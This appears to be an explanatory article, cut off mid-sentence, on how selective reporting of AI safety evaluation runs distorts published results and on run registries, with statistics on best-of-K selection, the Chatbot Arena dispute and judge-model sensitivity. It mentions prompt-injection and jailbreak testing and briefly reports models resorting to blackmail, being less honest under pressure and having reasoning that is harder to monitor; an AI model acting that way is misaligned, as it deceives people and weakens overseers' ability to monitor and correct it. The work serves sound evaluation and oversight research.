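# Registries of all AI evaluation runs as a safeguard against selective reporting of safety results

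## What evaluation runs are and why a report shows only some of them

A registry of AI evaluation runs is a proposed record of every safety test a developer runs on its AI models, including tests that crash and tests that staff abandon or repeat. Developers test a model many times before releasing it, but they publish only some of the results and seldom state how many others there were. A reader who sees one reassuring result therefore cannot tell whether it is typical or the best of them.

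The number usually appears in a model report, the document in which a developer publishes a model's safety evaluations. Companies also call it a system card or a model card. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological dangers, uses "model report" as the general name. One such report, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for two versions of its Claude model, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, is more than 200 pages long.

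### From a model to a published number

An evaluation run is one execution of a test on one model under one configuration, whether or not it finishes. The configuration is everything the testers set beforehand that can change the result: the model version, the prompts, the tools the model may use, the sampling settings (which control how random its answers are), the limit on time or attempts, the dataset and the scoring method.

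One test in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows the steps. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, worked with OpenAI to test for indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file in the hope that an AI system reading it will follow them.

The testers first had to pick a version of the model. Training produces a series of saved versions, known as checkpoints or snapshots, and a developer may keep variants of them with and without safeguards. Gray Swan used a checkpoint of Astra with safeguards switched on. It then had to choose the prompts and tools. It used 1,810 attacks from its own collection, set in situations where the model writes code, operates a computer or calls other software. A successful attack could lead to stolen data or an unauthorised payment. Gray Swan allowed 15 attempts per scenario.

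Someone then has to decide whether each output is harmful. Because there may be thousands of outputs, developers often leave this to a judge model, an AI model that scores another model's outputs. OpenAI's *Evaluations hub*, a web page of safety results, describes such an "autograder" for the company's standard tests of disallowed content. One of the autograder's two main measures is whether the tested model avoided producing unsafe output.

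The testers use the verdicts to compute a rate, usually the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests or attacks for which the tested model's output counts as harmful. Astra's rate was 8.5%, compared with 27.0% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Both figures estimate the chance that at least one attack in 15 attempts succeeds. OpenAI could have reported lower numbers for these models by quoting the chance for a single attempt, which the same chart also shows.

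The last step before writing the report is to compare the rate with a reference point, which here was the older model. For the most dangerous abilities, developers compare results with thresholds in their own safety policies, and interpreting the results can require judgement. Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5.1 could run a campaign of online manipulation, using a "helpful-only" variant that has no safeguards. Removing safeguards is one form of elicitation, the effort to bring out what a model can do through prompting, tools, fine-tuning (extra training for a purpose) or more computing time. The variant scored within the range that Anthropic associates with the second tier of its threshold for harmful manipulation. The company nevertheless classed the result as inconclusive because the test appeared saturated, meaning so easy that it could not separate strong models, and because its targets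 were simulated people. Readers can judge those reasons for themselves only because Anthropic included the awkward score in the report.

### Why many runs precede the published one

Developers usually repeat an evaluation run for ordinary reasons, such as a software fault that had to be fixed. On 22 September 2026, nineteen days after publishing the Astra card, OpenAI replaced the model's scores on HealthBench, a test of how well and how safely a model answers health questions, because the earlier evaluations had been misconfigured. A developer that never repeated runs would have left the wrong scores in place.

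Tests also need adjusting before they measure what they are meant to measure. For Astra, OpenAI built a simulated message board filled with instructions to misbehave, to see whether an AI agent would follow them. It revised the set-up repeatedly until the test produced the behaviour under study. Each revision normally involves a pilot run, a trial used to set up or adjust a test before the run meant to count. These revisions made the test harder to pass. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the planted instructions in 52% of samples, and Astra followed them in none.

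The model also changes during development. Anthropic takes snapshots at various points in training and states that the results in its card come from the final snapshots unless it specifies otherwise. Its outside testers examined different iterations too, some trained against harmful behaviour and some not. If an early snapshot fails a test, the developer may respond by training the fault away, and it would then be misleading to present the failure as a property of the released product.

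OpenAI warns that its policies, judge models and datasets change over time, so scores from older system cards are generally not comparable with new ones. A fair comparison therefore requires running the older models again. OpenAI also notes that results vary somewhat between runs even when nothing has changed.

OpenAI handled superseded results in the Astra card in two different ways on the same day. For HealthBench, it replaced the old scores in the table with corrected ones and added a dated note, which does not explain what the misconfiguration was. For the alignment evaluations, which test whether the model respects restrictions and deals honestly with users, OpenAI had updated some of the tests, and it pointed readers of the main text to an appendix with Astra's results on the new versions. Neither approach suggests bad faith, but only the second lets a reader see how much the change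 of test moved the score.

Selective reporting means choosing which runs, measures or analyses to report based on their results, without saying so. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of a research team that carries out three trials and publishes only the one with a positive result. The guidelines list undisclosed prompt engineering as a separate threat, since small changes of wording can substantially alter a model's output. A team can also bias its published results without intending to deceive. If it looks for bugs only after disappointing scores, it will skew the results while believing that it is only fixing errors. How large the bias can become depends on the number of runs and how widely their scores vary.

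### Three situations behind the same silence

China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) summarised a count by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Reuters reported in October 2026. SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models released between 2021 and 15 September 2026 by nine leading Chinese AI companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot.

| What SemiAnalysis found | Releases | Share of 857 |
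|---|---|---|
| A published safety result that it could match to the specific model | 31 | 3.6% |
| Such a result available at or before launch (part of the 31) | 9 | 1.1% |
| No safety disclosure at all | 813 | 94.9% |

The companies behind the 813 models in the last row could have tested them in private, and there are reasons to think that some did. A Chinese standards committee has published safety assessment requirements for companies that develop generative AI, and a national standard sets out basic safety requirements for their services. It is unclear how enforceable the standard's stricter parts are, according to the commentary in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence*, an English translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Chinese firms can also register models for assessment by CAICT, a state research institute that issues certificates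 and publicises results, according to the ChinAI newsletter's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. A missing result from a developer may therefore mean that it never ran a test, or that it ran one and did not publish the outcome.

The remedy depends on whether the developer ran the test. If it never did, outsiders should press for testing, because a record of runs would be empty. If it did but did not report the results, the evidence exists and the dispute is over access to it.

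A developer may also run a test many times and publish only one result. Its release would still be among SemiAnalysis's 31 and count as transparent. Counting publications cannot reveal this practice, because the developer's report would look the same as that of a competitor who ran the test once and published the result.

Longer reports do not solve this by themselves. In *PREP-Eval*, a 2026 protocol for planning and reporting AI evaluations, Carro, Burnell and colleagues looked at recent system cards from some of the largest developers and found very little information on why the developers had chosen the benchmarks they reported, or whether they had tested the model on others and left those out. Developers tended to justify a benchmark by its popularity. Carro and colleagues argue that without more information, a reader cannot know whether the findings are representative or overstate the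 model's safety. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for describing evaluations, includes a question about whether the evaluators ran the test on previous model versions and did not report it. It also calls for a timeline from the execution of a run to its release. Anthropic's statement about final snapshots covers only which version produced the published number.

Outside testers fill some of the gap, though on terms the developer partly controls. Anthropic ran most of the evaluations in its September card in-house. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), part of a comparison of AI companies' safety practices, OpenAI published excerpts from outside evaluators' reports and had the final say over the contents of its system cards. Some evaluators could publish on their own, but confidentiality agreements covered their work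 before release, and they needed approval before publishing it.

### Which way the incentive points

Carro and colleagues say developers have a strong incentive to present their systems in a positive light. Which results look positive depends on the test. On a leaderboard of useful skills, the developer wants a high score. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, calls the model the best to date for software engineering and quotes satisfied customers. On a test of harmful outputs, the developer wants a low score, and on a test of dangerous abilities, a low score can also spare the developer extra restrictions. Astra was the first model to reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety policy. The company had to restrict and encrypt access to the model even inside its own offices, and it paused internal work that did not yet comply. A result just below that level would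 have let it avoid at least some of these measures.

The most flattering run therefore differs in each case. To make a model appear skilled, a team can try many prompts and keep the best result. To make it appear incapable of something dangerous, a team can make few attempts, give the model poor tools, or test a version trained to refuse. A low score can come from weak elicitation as well as from a weak model, which is why *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), a review of reports on chemical and biological risk, repeats the caution that such results are a lower bound on what a model can do. In tests for harmful outputs, a team can add extra safety instructions to the prompt, which improved how Mythos 5.1 handled harmful requests in Anthropic's tests.

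A developer could even report a low rate of harm from a cautious configuration alongside a high usefulness score from a permissive one, and so describe a product that no customer can buy. Anthropic could easily have done this, because Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with stricter and looser safeguards, respectively. But it states throughout its card which of the two it evaluated.

Developers also have commercial reasons to publish alarming results. Hacking ability is a selling point as well as a danger, and Anthropic sells a security product that runs on Mythos 5.1. Alarming findings can also bring publicity. Leikeji, a Chinese technology outlet, argued that Anthropic's report of a model resorting to blackmail promoted the company better than any product launch, but its evidence is the volume of headlines, and it has none about what the company intended. Developers also publish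 unflattering results. OpenAI reported that Astra's written reasoning had become harder to monitor than its predecessor's, and Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. These admissions are some evidence that model reports are more than advertising, but a reader cannot learn from them how many runs lie behind a particular favourable figure.

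### The proposal

A run registry would supply that number. It is a time-stamped record meant to contain every run, reported or not, within a stated scope, such as all safety evaluations of a model from a certain stage of training onwards. Each entry would hold the configuration, the result and what became of the run. If the testers found a fault and set the result aside, they would record the reason and keep the entry, marked as invalidated. Someone checking a published attack success rate could then see whether it came from the only run, the last of four after three documented crashes, or the lowest of twenty that all worked. The developer could still repeat tests and decide which result best represents the model, but others would be able to see that it had done so. A registry differs in this respect from the preregistration that Carro and colleagues propose, in which testers deposit a test's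 plan before the results are known.

Whether developers should have to keep such a record depends on how strong three objections are. One is that developers could game the registry, because it contains only what somebody enters in it. A developer could run the revealing tests informally, on a checkpoint just outside the registry's scope, and register the test only after it knew the result.

A second problem with registering every run is the expense. Storage may be the smaller part of it, because people also have to describe failed runs well enough for others to understand them. A cautious company could also decide to test less if every bad result leaves a permanent record that a regulator or court might read.

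The third reason is confidentiality. A full record of attempts to draw weapons knowledge or hacking skill out of a model would show attackers which attempts worked and competitors what the company is building. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* says that security concerns may already keep some developers from publishing example questions from their chemical and biological tests. It recommends that they publish as much as they safely can and give the full details to an independent third party. A registry could likewise be complete but open only to a few readers.

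## How picking among runs distorts a reported score

A developer that publishes the lowest of twenty attack success rates reports a number that is too low, even if all twenty runs were sound. In simple cases, the size of the error can be worked out in a few lines of arithmetic.

### The gain from taking the best of K runs

A run's score has two parts. One is the true rate, meaning the average that the configuration would reach over an endless series of runs. The other is an error that comes from the luck of the particular run. These errors average out to zero as long as nobody chooses among them. Best-of-K selection, which means carrying out K runs and reporting only the most favourable, tends to pick a run with a lucky error. If the runs are independent and their errors follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, then

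$$\text{expected gain} = \sigma \times m_K$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the scores from run to run, and m_K is the expected maximum of K random draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For ten runs, m_K is about 1.54. On a test of harmful outputs, where a low score looks good, the gain lowers the reported rate.

Suppose a model's true harmful-output rate is 8% and the limit is 5%. Each run has 200 independent trials, so the model passes if at most ten outputs are harmful. A single run has a 6.9% chance of passing, by the exact binomial formula. The chance that at least one of ten runs passes is 1 − (1 − 0.069)^10, or 51%.

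| Runs (K) | m_K | Average lowest rate, by the formula | Chance that at least one run passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 8.0% | 7% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6.9% | 13% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 5.8% | 30% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 5.0% | 51% |
| 20 | 1.87 | 4.4% | 76% |

A developer that kept going until a run passed would need 14 or 15 runs on average. If it instead pooled the 2,000 trials of ten runs into one result, the model would pass less than one time in a million. The ten runs together contain ample evidence that the model is over the limit, but reporting only a selected run leaves that evidence out.

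Picking the best run helps a model that narrowly misses the limit much more than one that misses it by a lot. A model with a true rate of 12% has only about a 0.6% chance of passing at least one of ten runs. A model with a true rate of 4% meets the limit but still fails a single run of this size 18% of the time, so its developer would have a legitimate reason to test again.

The multiplier m_K grows slowly with the number of runs. Going from ten runs to a hundred raises it from 1.54 to 2.51, which adds less than one standard deviation to the gain. Cutting each run from 200 trials to 50 doubles σ and therefore doubles the gain for any number of runs. Picking the best of a few small runs can therefore inflate a score more than picking the best of many large ones.

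### Runs that resemble one another

The figure of 51% assumes independent runs. Real runs often share part of their luck, most obviously when the developer uses the same 200 prompts each time. If those prompts happen to be easy, all ten runs will look good, and choosing among them adds little. When every pair of runs has a correlation of ρ, the formula becomes σ × m_K × √(1 − ρ). For the 8% model and ten runs, the normal approximation gives these values:

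| Correlation between runs | Expected gain (percentage points) | Chance that at least one of ten passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 51% |
| 0.5 | 2.1 | 31% |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 15% |
| 1 | 0 | 7% |

Even when runs are highly correlated, the published rate can be inaccurate, because the runs share some chance error. No record of the runs would reveal that error.

Some evidence suggests that repeated safety runs on the same cases give similar results. *SkillSafetyBench* (2026), which tests attacks on AI agents, includes a check that ran the same 60 cases three times. In 27 of 30 risk categories, the number of successful attacks differed by at most one between runs. This evidence is limited because each category has only two cases on average, so a difference of one is half the possible range.

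The correlation is also hard for an outside reader to guess. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculated that 27 correlated model variants call for the same correction as 5 to 19 independent ones, depending on how alike the variants are. They also trained five variants of a small language model and compared their answers on two tests, a large one of general knowledge and a much smaller one of school mathematics. Across all questions, the correlation was about 0.90. But the ranking used the average of the two test scores, and the correlation on that average was 0.46, because most of the sampling noise came from the small mathematics test. It rose to 0.92 when Yang and Chen treated whole subjects in the knowledge test, instead of single questions, as the unit of sampling. A reader would need to know which of these correlations applies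 to the published score.

### The dispute over Chatbot Arena

The best-documented case of private repeated testing comes from Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard of general usefulness. Members of the public put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The site turns these "battles" into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that one model beats another depends on the difference between their ratings. A model that leads another by 50 points on the usual Elo scale is expected to win about 57% of their battles.

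Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined records of 2 million battles covering 243 models from 42 providers, from January 2024 to April 2025. They also collected about 5,800 battles from the site between January and March 2025 to find models that companies were testing under false names. They traced 10 private variants to Google and 27 to Meta, which was preparing to release Llama 4. Including the site's separate image leaderboard brought Meta's total to 43. The providers did not have to publish these variants or their scores.

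Singh and colleagues could not see the private scores, so they could not measure Meta's gain directly. They estimated the possible gain in two other ways, one of which was a simulation of a family of variants with an average rating of 1200. In the simulation, choosing the best of 20 variants raised the expected score by about 50 points, and a weaker family with many private tries could overtake a stronger one with a single entry. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction, because a summary in the same version of the paper still gives about 100 points for only ten variants.

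The other was a live experiment. In March 2025 the team submitted two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B model without telling the site they were the same. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. The team also submitted two different versions of a larger model, both of which had done well in Cohere's internal tests. These scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

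Singh and colleagues also objected to how Arena shared data and removed models. They estimated that Google had received 19.2% of all the site's data and OpenAI 20.4%. In a training experiment, raising the share of Arena data in the mix from zero to 70% lifted a model's win rate on a related benchmark from 23.5% to 49.9%. The site had also quietly stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, while officially listing 47 as retired. Singh and colleagues recommended that Arena permanently publish every submitted score, including those of private variants, and cap the number of variants a provider may test at once, for example at three. Publishing every score permanently would amount to a public run registry for one leaderboard. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard and had complained about how seldom its models appeared there, so they had an interest in the outcome.

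#### Arena's reply

LMArena, which runs the site, rejected most of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It said that any provider could test as many variants as capacity allowed, and that it had published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024. It pointed out that the scores of the two identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals, and argued that helping a company find its best model is part of a benchmark's purpose.

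A technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, objected that the original simulation drew scores from a bell curve whose width Singh and colleagues had chosen themselves, and that this width determined the result. The revised paper instead generates battles and fits the Bradley–Terry model to them. However, the simulated variants still differ in true strength as well as in luck, as the note also objected, so the 50 points combine real improvement with luck. LMArena's own simulation used identical submissions, started from real Arena data, and found a negligible effect of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. LMArena said this effect would fade as new votes arrived.

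#### Selecting on luck and selecting a better model

Arena is right to separate the two. A company that tests ten variants and releases the one voters like best has made a better product, at least by the voters' standard. When variants differ in both true quality and luck, the winner is usually somewhat better and somewhat lucky. If τ is the standard deviation of the true rates and σ that of the errors, the real share of the expected gain is τ² / (τ² + σ²). Suppose ten variants have an average harmful-output rate of 8%, and τ and σ are both 1.9 points. The lowest-scoring variant will score about 3.8% on average, while its true rate will be about 5.9%. Half of the apparent improvement is real, but the developer would still report a pass for a model that is over the 5% limit.

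Arena is also right about how much luck affects its ratings. The identical copies' scores had margins of roughly 20 points either way. If those are 95% intervals, two copies of the same model would differ by about 12 points on average, so a gap of 17 is unremarkable. Taking the better of two such scores adds about 6 points on average. The 38-point gap between the two different versions is harder to explain by chance alone, and probably reflects some real difference in how much voters liked them.

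Singh and colleagues are right that selection raises the expected score, and the gap between the identical copies shows that a few points can move a model several places. They also have a stronger case than Arena on disclosure. Readers of the leaderboard could not see that a score was the best of 27, and Arena implicitly conceded that its policy had been unclear when it promised to state explicitly that providers may test several variants. Arena's defence of choosing the best variant also fails if the company then sells a different one, and Singh and colleagues found no guarantee that the leaderboard version was the one customers could use.

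Arena has since changed its rules. Its policy of 30 April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still lets providers test several unreleased variants under anonymous labels and see the results privately. A provider can withdraw a variant before it has collected enough votes. If the provider later releases a model tested this way, Arena marks its score as preliminary until it collects enough fresh votes. This rule is broader than the one planned in the original reply, which would have applied only to providers that tested more than ten variants in parallel. To get a score at launch for a model offered early on Arena, a provider must also confirm in writing that it will release the same model to the public.

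The policy does not require anyone to publish the number of variants. It also gives no figure for "enough" fresh votes and does not specify whether Arena adds them to the old ones. If Arena does, the part of the score due to luck shrinks only gradually. After 3,000 votes during selection and 2,000 afterwards, about three-fifths of it would remain. Safety tests in a model report usually lack even this correction, because no fresh trials follow publication.

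### Errors that more votes leave in place

In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) used 4,676 Arena battles to estimate the gain from best-of-K selection. The estimates use the formula above, with σ covering the noise of the whole scoring process and K set to 27, the number of Meta's variants. They compare human voting with two kinds of automated scoring.

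| Who decides the battles | Gain at K = 27 with a median of 163 votes per model | Projected gain at 3,464 votes per model |
|---|---|---|
| Human voters | 45 points | 10 points |
| One judge model with one prompt | 56 points | 41 points |
| Average of three judge models and five prompts | 32 points | 7 points |

The human figures support Arena's side of the argument. Random error in a score shrinks with the square root of the number of votes. Messing's 45 points become about 12 when rescaled to 50 tests and 3,000 votes, close to the 11 that LMArena found in its own simulation.

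With a single judge model and prompt, the gain falls much less, from 56 points to 41, because a judge's leniency does not depend on how many outputs it scores. A simplified version of the variance explains why:

$$\sigma^2 \approx \frac{\text{variance between items}}{N} + \frac{\text{variance between judges}}{J} + \frac{\text{variance between prompts}}{V}$$

Here N is the number of test items or battles, J the number of judge models and V the number of prompt wordings. More battles reduce only the first term. If a judge scores a certain kind of answer too high, it will keep doing so however many examples are added, and only other judges can offset the error. The usual margins of error leave out the last two terms, so with more data they narrow around the wrong number. In Messing's simulation, 95% intervals from a single judge and prompt contained the average of all judges and prompts only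 78% of the time once there were 2,000 battles.

A developer can exploit this part of the noise only if it can change the judge or the prompt between runs. Messing's estimate assumes it can. An outside leaderboard that fixes both in advance would limit this, but a company that runs its own safety tests normally chooses both itself.

### What a reader can correct when K is known

Suppose a developer reports a harmful-output rate of 4.5% from 200 trials and says this was the best of ten independent runs with the same configuration. The reader can reverse the formula to find the true rate whose best of ten would average 4.5%. That rate is about 7.3%, so the model probably fails the test it was reported to pass. This correction is right only on average. If the developer gave all ten results, the reader could instead take their mean, which would have a standard error of about 0.6 points and require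 no assumption about how lucky the best run was.

Without the correlation between runs, K gives only a range for the corrected estimate. The estimate would be 5.3% if the ten runs had a correlation of 0.9, and it would stay at 4.5% if their errors were identical. A report of "best of ten" could therefore come from a model that meets the limit or from one that exceeds it by almost half.

Yang and Chen calculate with how many hidden tries a published lead would still be statistically significant, under each assumed correlation between the variants tried. The top entry on an early version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a ranking of freely downloadable models, had a lead that would normally count as significant. Under their basic calculation, the lead stayed significant with 13 to 17 hidden variants at low to moderate correlations. With 27, it stayed significant only if the correlation was at least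 0.69, or 0.85 after allowing for other estimation errors. Hidden selection hardly mattered for most entries, because 391 of the 394 leads over the next-ranked competitor were too small to be significant even without it.

The correction becomes even less reliable when the runs differ in configuration. If a developer tries ten sets of safety instructions and reports the lowest rate, part of the difference between the runs comes from the instructions rather than chance, so subtracting the full best-of-ten gain would overcorrect. But if the developer sells the model with a different set of instructions, even a correctly adjusted figure doesn't describe the product on sale. The reader would need to know the configuration of each run and of the product, as well as K.

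K is also a poor measure of the search if the developer writes each new prompt after seeing the last score. Ten guided attempts can improve a score more than ten prepared in advance, because each guided attempt builds on what worked before. Yang and Chen exclude this kind of search from their guarantee. They suggest that leaderboards ask developers for a record of how they fixed their candidates before seeing any benchmark results, and warn that a declared count alone does not prove that a developer fixed them in advance.

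### A fresh confirmatory run

A simpler way to remove the lucky part of a score is for the developer to search as much as it likes, fix the winning configuration, test it once more on new trials and report that result whatever it is. The luck that made the configuration win does not affect the new trials, so their errors again average out to zero. The reader does not need to know K, the correlation or anything else about the search. In the worked example, the 8% model passes a confirmatory run of 200 trials 7% of the time, whether ten runs or a hundred came before it. With 1,000 trials, it would pass less than 0.1% of the time.

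Several studies show that scores change when testers pick the top result on one set of data and measure it on another. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, randomly split the tasks of 14 benchmarks in half, ranked the models on one half and rescored them on the other. The top-ranked model's two scores differed by 2.38 percentage points on average. A statistical correction calculated from the first half reduced the difference to 0.73 points, but it required every model's result on every task, which readers of a model report do not have. Otherwise, testers need more data to reduce the inflation, and halving it takes about four times as many tasks.

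In safety testing, the bias can also make a model look worse. *The Great Pretender* (2026), a study of attacks that try to get past a model's safeguards, found that scoring an attack on a single output overstated the attack success rate by 12 to 24 percentage points. An attack that worked once may have succeeded by chance. Scoring each attack on repeated outputs corrected the bias.

*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adapts the confirmatory run for developers who search through many prompts. When the search ends, the method freezes a shortlist and repeatedly splits a separate pool of test items, using one part to weight the candidates and the other to score them. In experiments with eleven freely available models, the winning prompt's original score could be too optimistic, and reporting it could change the conclusion about whether tuning the prompt had helped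 at all. The method estimates how well the whole process of choosing from the shortlist performs, so its result may differ from the score of the prompt the developer finally uses.

The new trials also need new prompts, because a winner that happened to suit the old ones will keep that advantage if the developer reuses them. The developer must run the confirmation only once, since repeating it until it passes is also best-of-K selection. An outside tester who holds a set of unseen prompts and publishes the result of a single run could assure readers that both conditions were met, without any record of the developer's earlier attempts.

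A confirmatory run cannot correct an error in the configuration itself. If the developer chose a lenient judge model during the search, that judge will be just as lenient in the confirmatory run. Other judges or human reviewers would have to score the new outputs to reveal the leniency.

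## How much configurations, judge models and elicitation can move a safety result

In the worked example above, chance typically moved the score of a 200-trial run by about two percentage points in either direction. A developer can move a score much further by changing the configuration. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, changed only the wording of the judge's instructions and kept the tested models, their answers and the judge model the same. The harmful-output rate of one model, DeepSeek V3, ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% depending on the wording, a gap that more trials would not close.

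### Who decides that an output is harmful

Zhang collected one answer from each of six models to the 400 requests in HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, and wrote 12 versions of the judge's instructions using the same definition of harm. Some versions told the judge to assess an answer claim by claim and others as a whole, and some gave it the role of an experienced safety expert. These differences affected the results less than phrasing did. Changing only the surface wording of the instructions moved the share of one model's answers judged harmful by 20.1 percentage points.

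| Tested model | Lowest harmful-output rate | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.3% | 37.5% |
| GLM-5 | 7.9% | 26.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.8% | 21.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 3.9% | 17.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.2% | 5.2% |
| MiniMax M2 | 0.0% | 4.2% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-4.1 would each pass the worked example's 5% limit under some wordings and fail it under others. The wording would not change the verdict for any of the other three models.

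Most of this movement came from requests to reproduce copyrighted text, which make up a quarter of HarmBench. Their rate moved by 39.6 points, compared with 4.3 for chemical and biological requests and 3.5 for cybercrime. The wording therefore mattered much less for the dangers that worry regulators most, although 4.3 points is still a lot when the average rate for chemical and biological requests was 5.5%. Zhang had no human verdicts for comparison, so the experiment does not show which wording was most accurate.

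Replacing the judge can reverse which of two models looks safer. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) cites an example from a study of jailbreaks, which are attacks that get a model past its safeguards. With a judge that applied fixed rules, the measured attack success rate was 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With a judge based on ChatGPT, it was 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet.

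Chouldechova and colleagues explain how this can happen with a short formula. Let α be the true share of harmful outputs, *t* the share of harmful outputs that the judge catches, and *f* the share of harmless outputs that it wrongly flags. On average,

$$\text{measured rate} = t\alpha + f(1-\alpha)$$

The share of harmful outputs a judge catches (*t*) and the share of harmless ones it wrongly flags (*f*) may differ between models, for instance because one model refuses in an unusual style. In one example, half of each of two models' outputs are harmful (α = 50%), and the judge classifies 80% of each model's outputs correctly. For the first model, the judge catches 90% of the harmful outputs and wrongly flags 30% of the harmless ones, so the model scores 60%. For the second, those figures are 76% and 16%, so it scores 46%.

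*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared automatic judges with human raters. People rated 6,642 outputs from five kinds of attack on four freely available models, using a scale from 1 (harmless) to 5 (fully compliant with the harmful request). An automatic judge had flagged all of these outputs as harmful, but by the paper's counts, people agreed in only 1,437 cases, or 22%. (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless outputs, but it also reports that the lowest ratings were the most common, which supports the counts.) Four other judges then classified a subset that was half harmful and half harmless, and on average they did little better than guessing. Adding judges did not solve the problem, because for some requests almost all the judges gave the same wrong answer.

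These accuracy figures apply to difficult cases. The sample left out the many plain refusals that any judge would recognise, so the same judges would be right more often across a whole test. It also left out harmful outputs that the first judge had missed, so the audit cannot show how often a judge makes a model look too safe. It does show that judges can greatly overstate harm. One attack, which tries up to 10,000 variations of a request, had the highest success rate in one comparison but the lowest after a correction for false alarms.

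A developer that dislikes a high attack success rate may therefore have a good reason to change the judge. *MUSE* (2026), which describes a safety-testing platform, compared two judges on the same 190 outputs. GPT-4o judged that 12.1% of them complied with the harmful request, and GPT-5.2 judged that 4.7% did. The platform's developers chose GPT-5.2, partly because GPT-4o was also the attacker and one of the models under test. Their reason is sound, and they published both figures. If they had published only the second, readers could not have known that the choice of judge cut the rate by more than half.

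### Software faults and scoring rules

Before anyone can score an answer, software has to send the prompt, decide when the model should stop writing and pick out the answer. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby et al., 2026) audited these steps in eight cybersecurity benchmarks, using ten models and 48,662 questions. One benchmark cut off every response at the first line break. Qwen3.6 writes out its reasoning first, so it never reached an answer, and fixing the fault raised its score by 85.9 points. Another benchmark allowed five tokens (word fragments) per answer, but the service that hosted GPT-5.4 required a limit of at least 16, so every request failed. The model scored 0.3% from letters that happened to appear in the error messages. With a limit of 16 tokens, it scored 81.4%. A third benchmark left unreadable answers out of the score, so Gemma-4 scored 100% after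 giving only two readable answers out of 1,000, both correct.

Anyone who read the raw outputs would notice faults like these. Scoring choices usually had a much smaller effect. Berriche and colleagues compared two common ways of scoring multiple-choice answers and found a median difference of 2.8 points among the affected models, although the largest was 40.9. The faults still matter for selective reporting because the developer decides when to look for them. A score of 0.3% on a test of hacking knowledge would look reassuring, and a company that hoped for a low score would have little incentive to investigate.

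Reasonable testing choices can also change scores substantially. In *There Is No Neutral Harness*, Parupudi (2026) gave 12 freely available models the same 3,679 multiple-choice questions under 26 configurations, all of kinds that testers use. The configurations differed in the order and labelling of the options, in the prompt, and in whether the software read the model's written answer or compared the probabilities the model gave each option. One model, gemma4-31b, scored from 31% to 89%. Scores for the model that varied least still spanned 18.5 points.

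Much of this spread comes from the two configurations that use probabilities. Someone who considers that method unsuitable for chat models would leave those two out and see a smaller effect. But labelling the options with digits instead of letters alone changed which of two leading models came first, whatever the order of the options. The questions test general knowledge and reasoning, so scores on a safety test might move more or less.

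### Prompts, settings and repeated attempts

Each extra choice multiplies the number of possible configurations. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) combined nine models, three system prompts, five questions and several other options into 2,430 versions of one experiment on anchoring, the tendency of a number seen first to pull a later estimate towards it. On an index where people usually score between 0.3 and 0.6, the results ranged from below zero, meaning that the number pushed estimates away, to above 1, so a researcher could have picked versions to support almost any conclusion.

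The experiment concerns anchoring, not safety, and part of the spread reflects real differences between the nine models. A developer reporting on one particular model cannot choose among nine, but it can vary the prompts and settings just as easily. Vaccaro estimates that running one more configuration takes seconds and costs pennies, whereas repeating a human experiment means recruiting and paying participants again.

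The number of attempts can matter more than the prompt. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a study in which a new jailbreak succeeded on 89% of requests and an older one on 31%. The new method sampled 392 answers to each request and kept the one that looked most harmful, while the older one sampled only one. An attack that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 attempts. To test the effect of repetition alone, the team sent Llama 2 7B Chat 160 requests without any jailbreak, 50 times each, using very random sampling. At least one answer was judged harmful for 83% of the requests. An earlier study had found 31% with one answer per request, though it used a different judge.

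A developer could also raise or lower its rate, without altering the model, by changing the share of harmless requests in the test. Many of those 160 requests were harmless, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that only one of ten requests meant to break OpenAI's rules on political activity clearly did so.

### Testing with and without safeguards

A developer also chooses which version of the model to test. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, argue that companies should publish results from before and after they apply safety measures. The team works at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation. A test without safeguards estimates what someone could do after getting around them or stealing the model. A test with safeguards estimates what a user of the product could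 do. Bowen and colleagues set out what follows from each combination of results:

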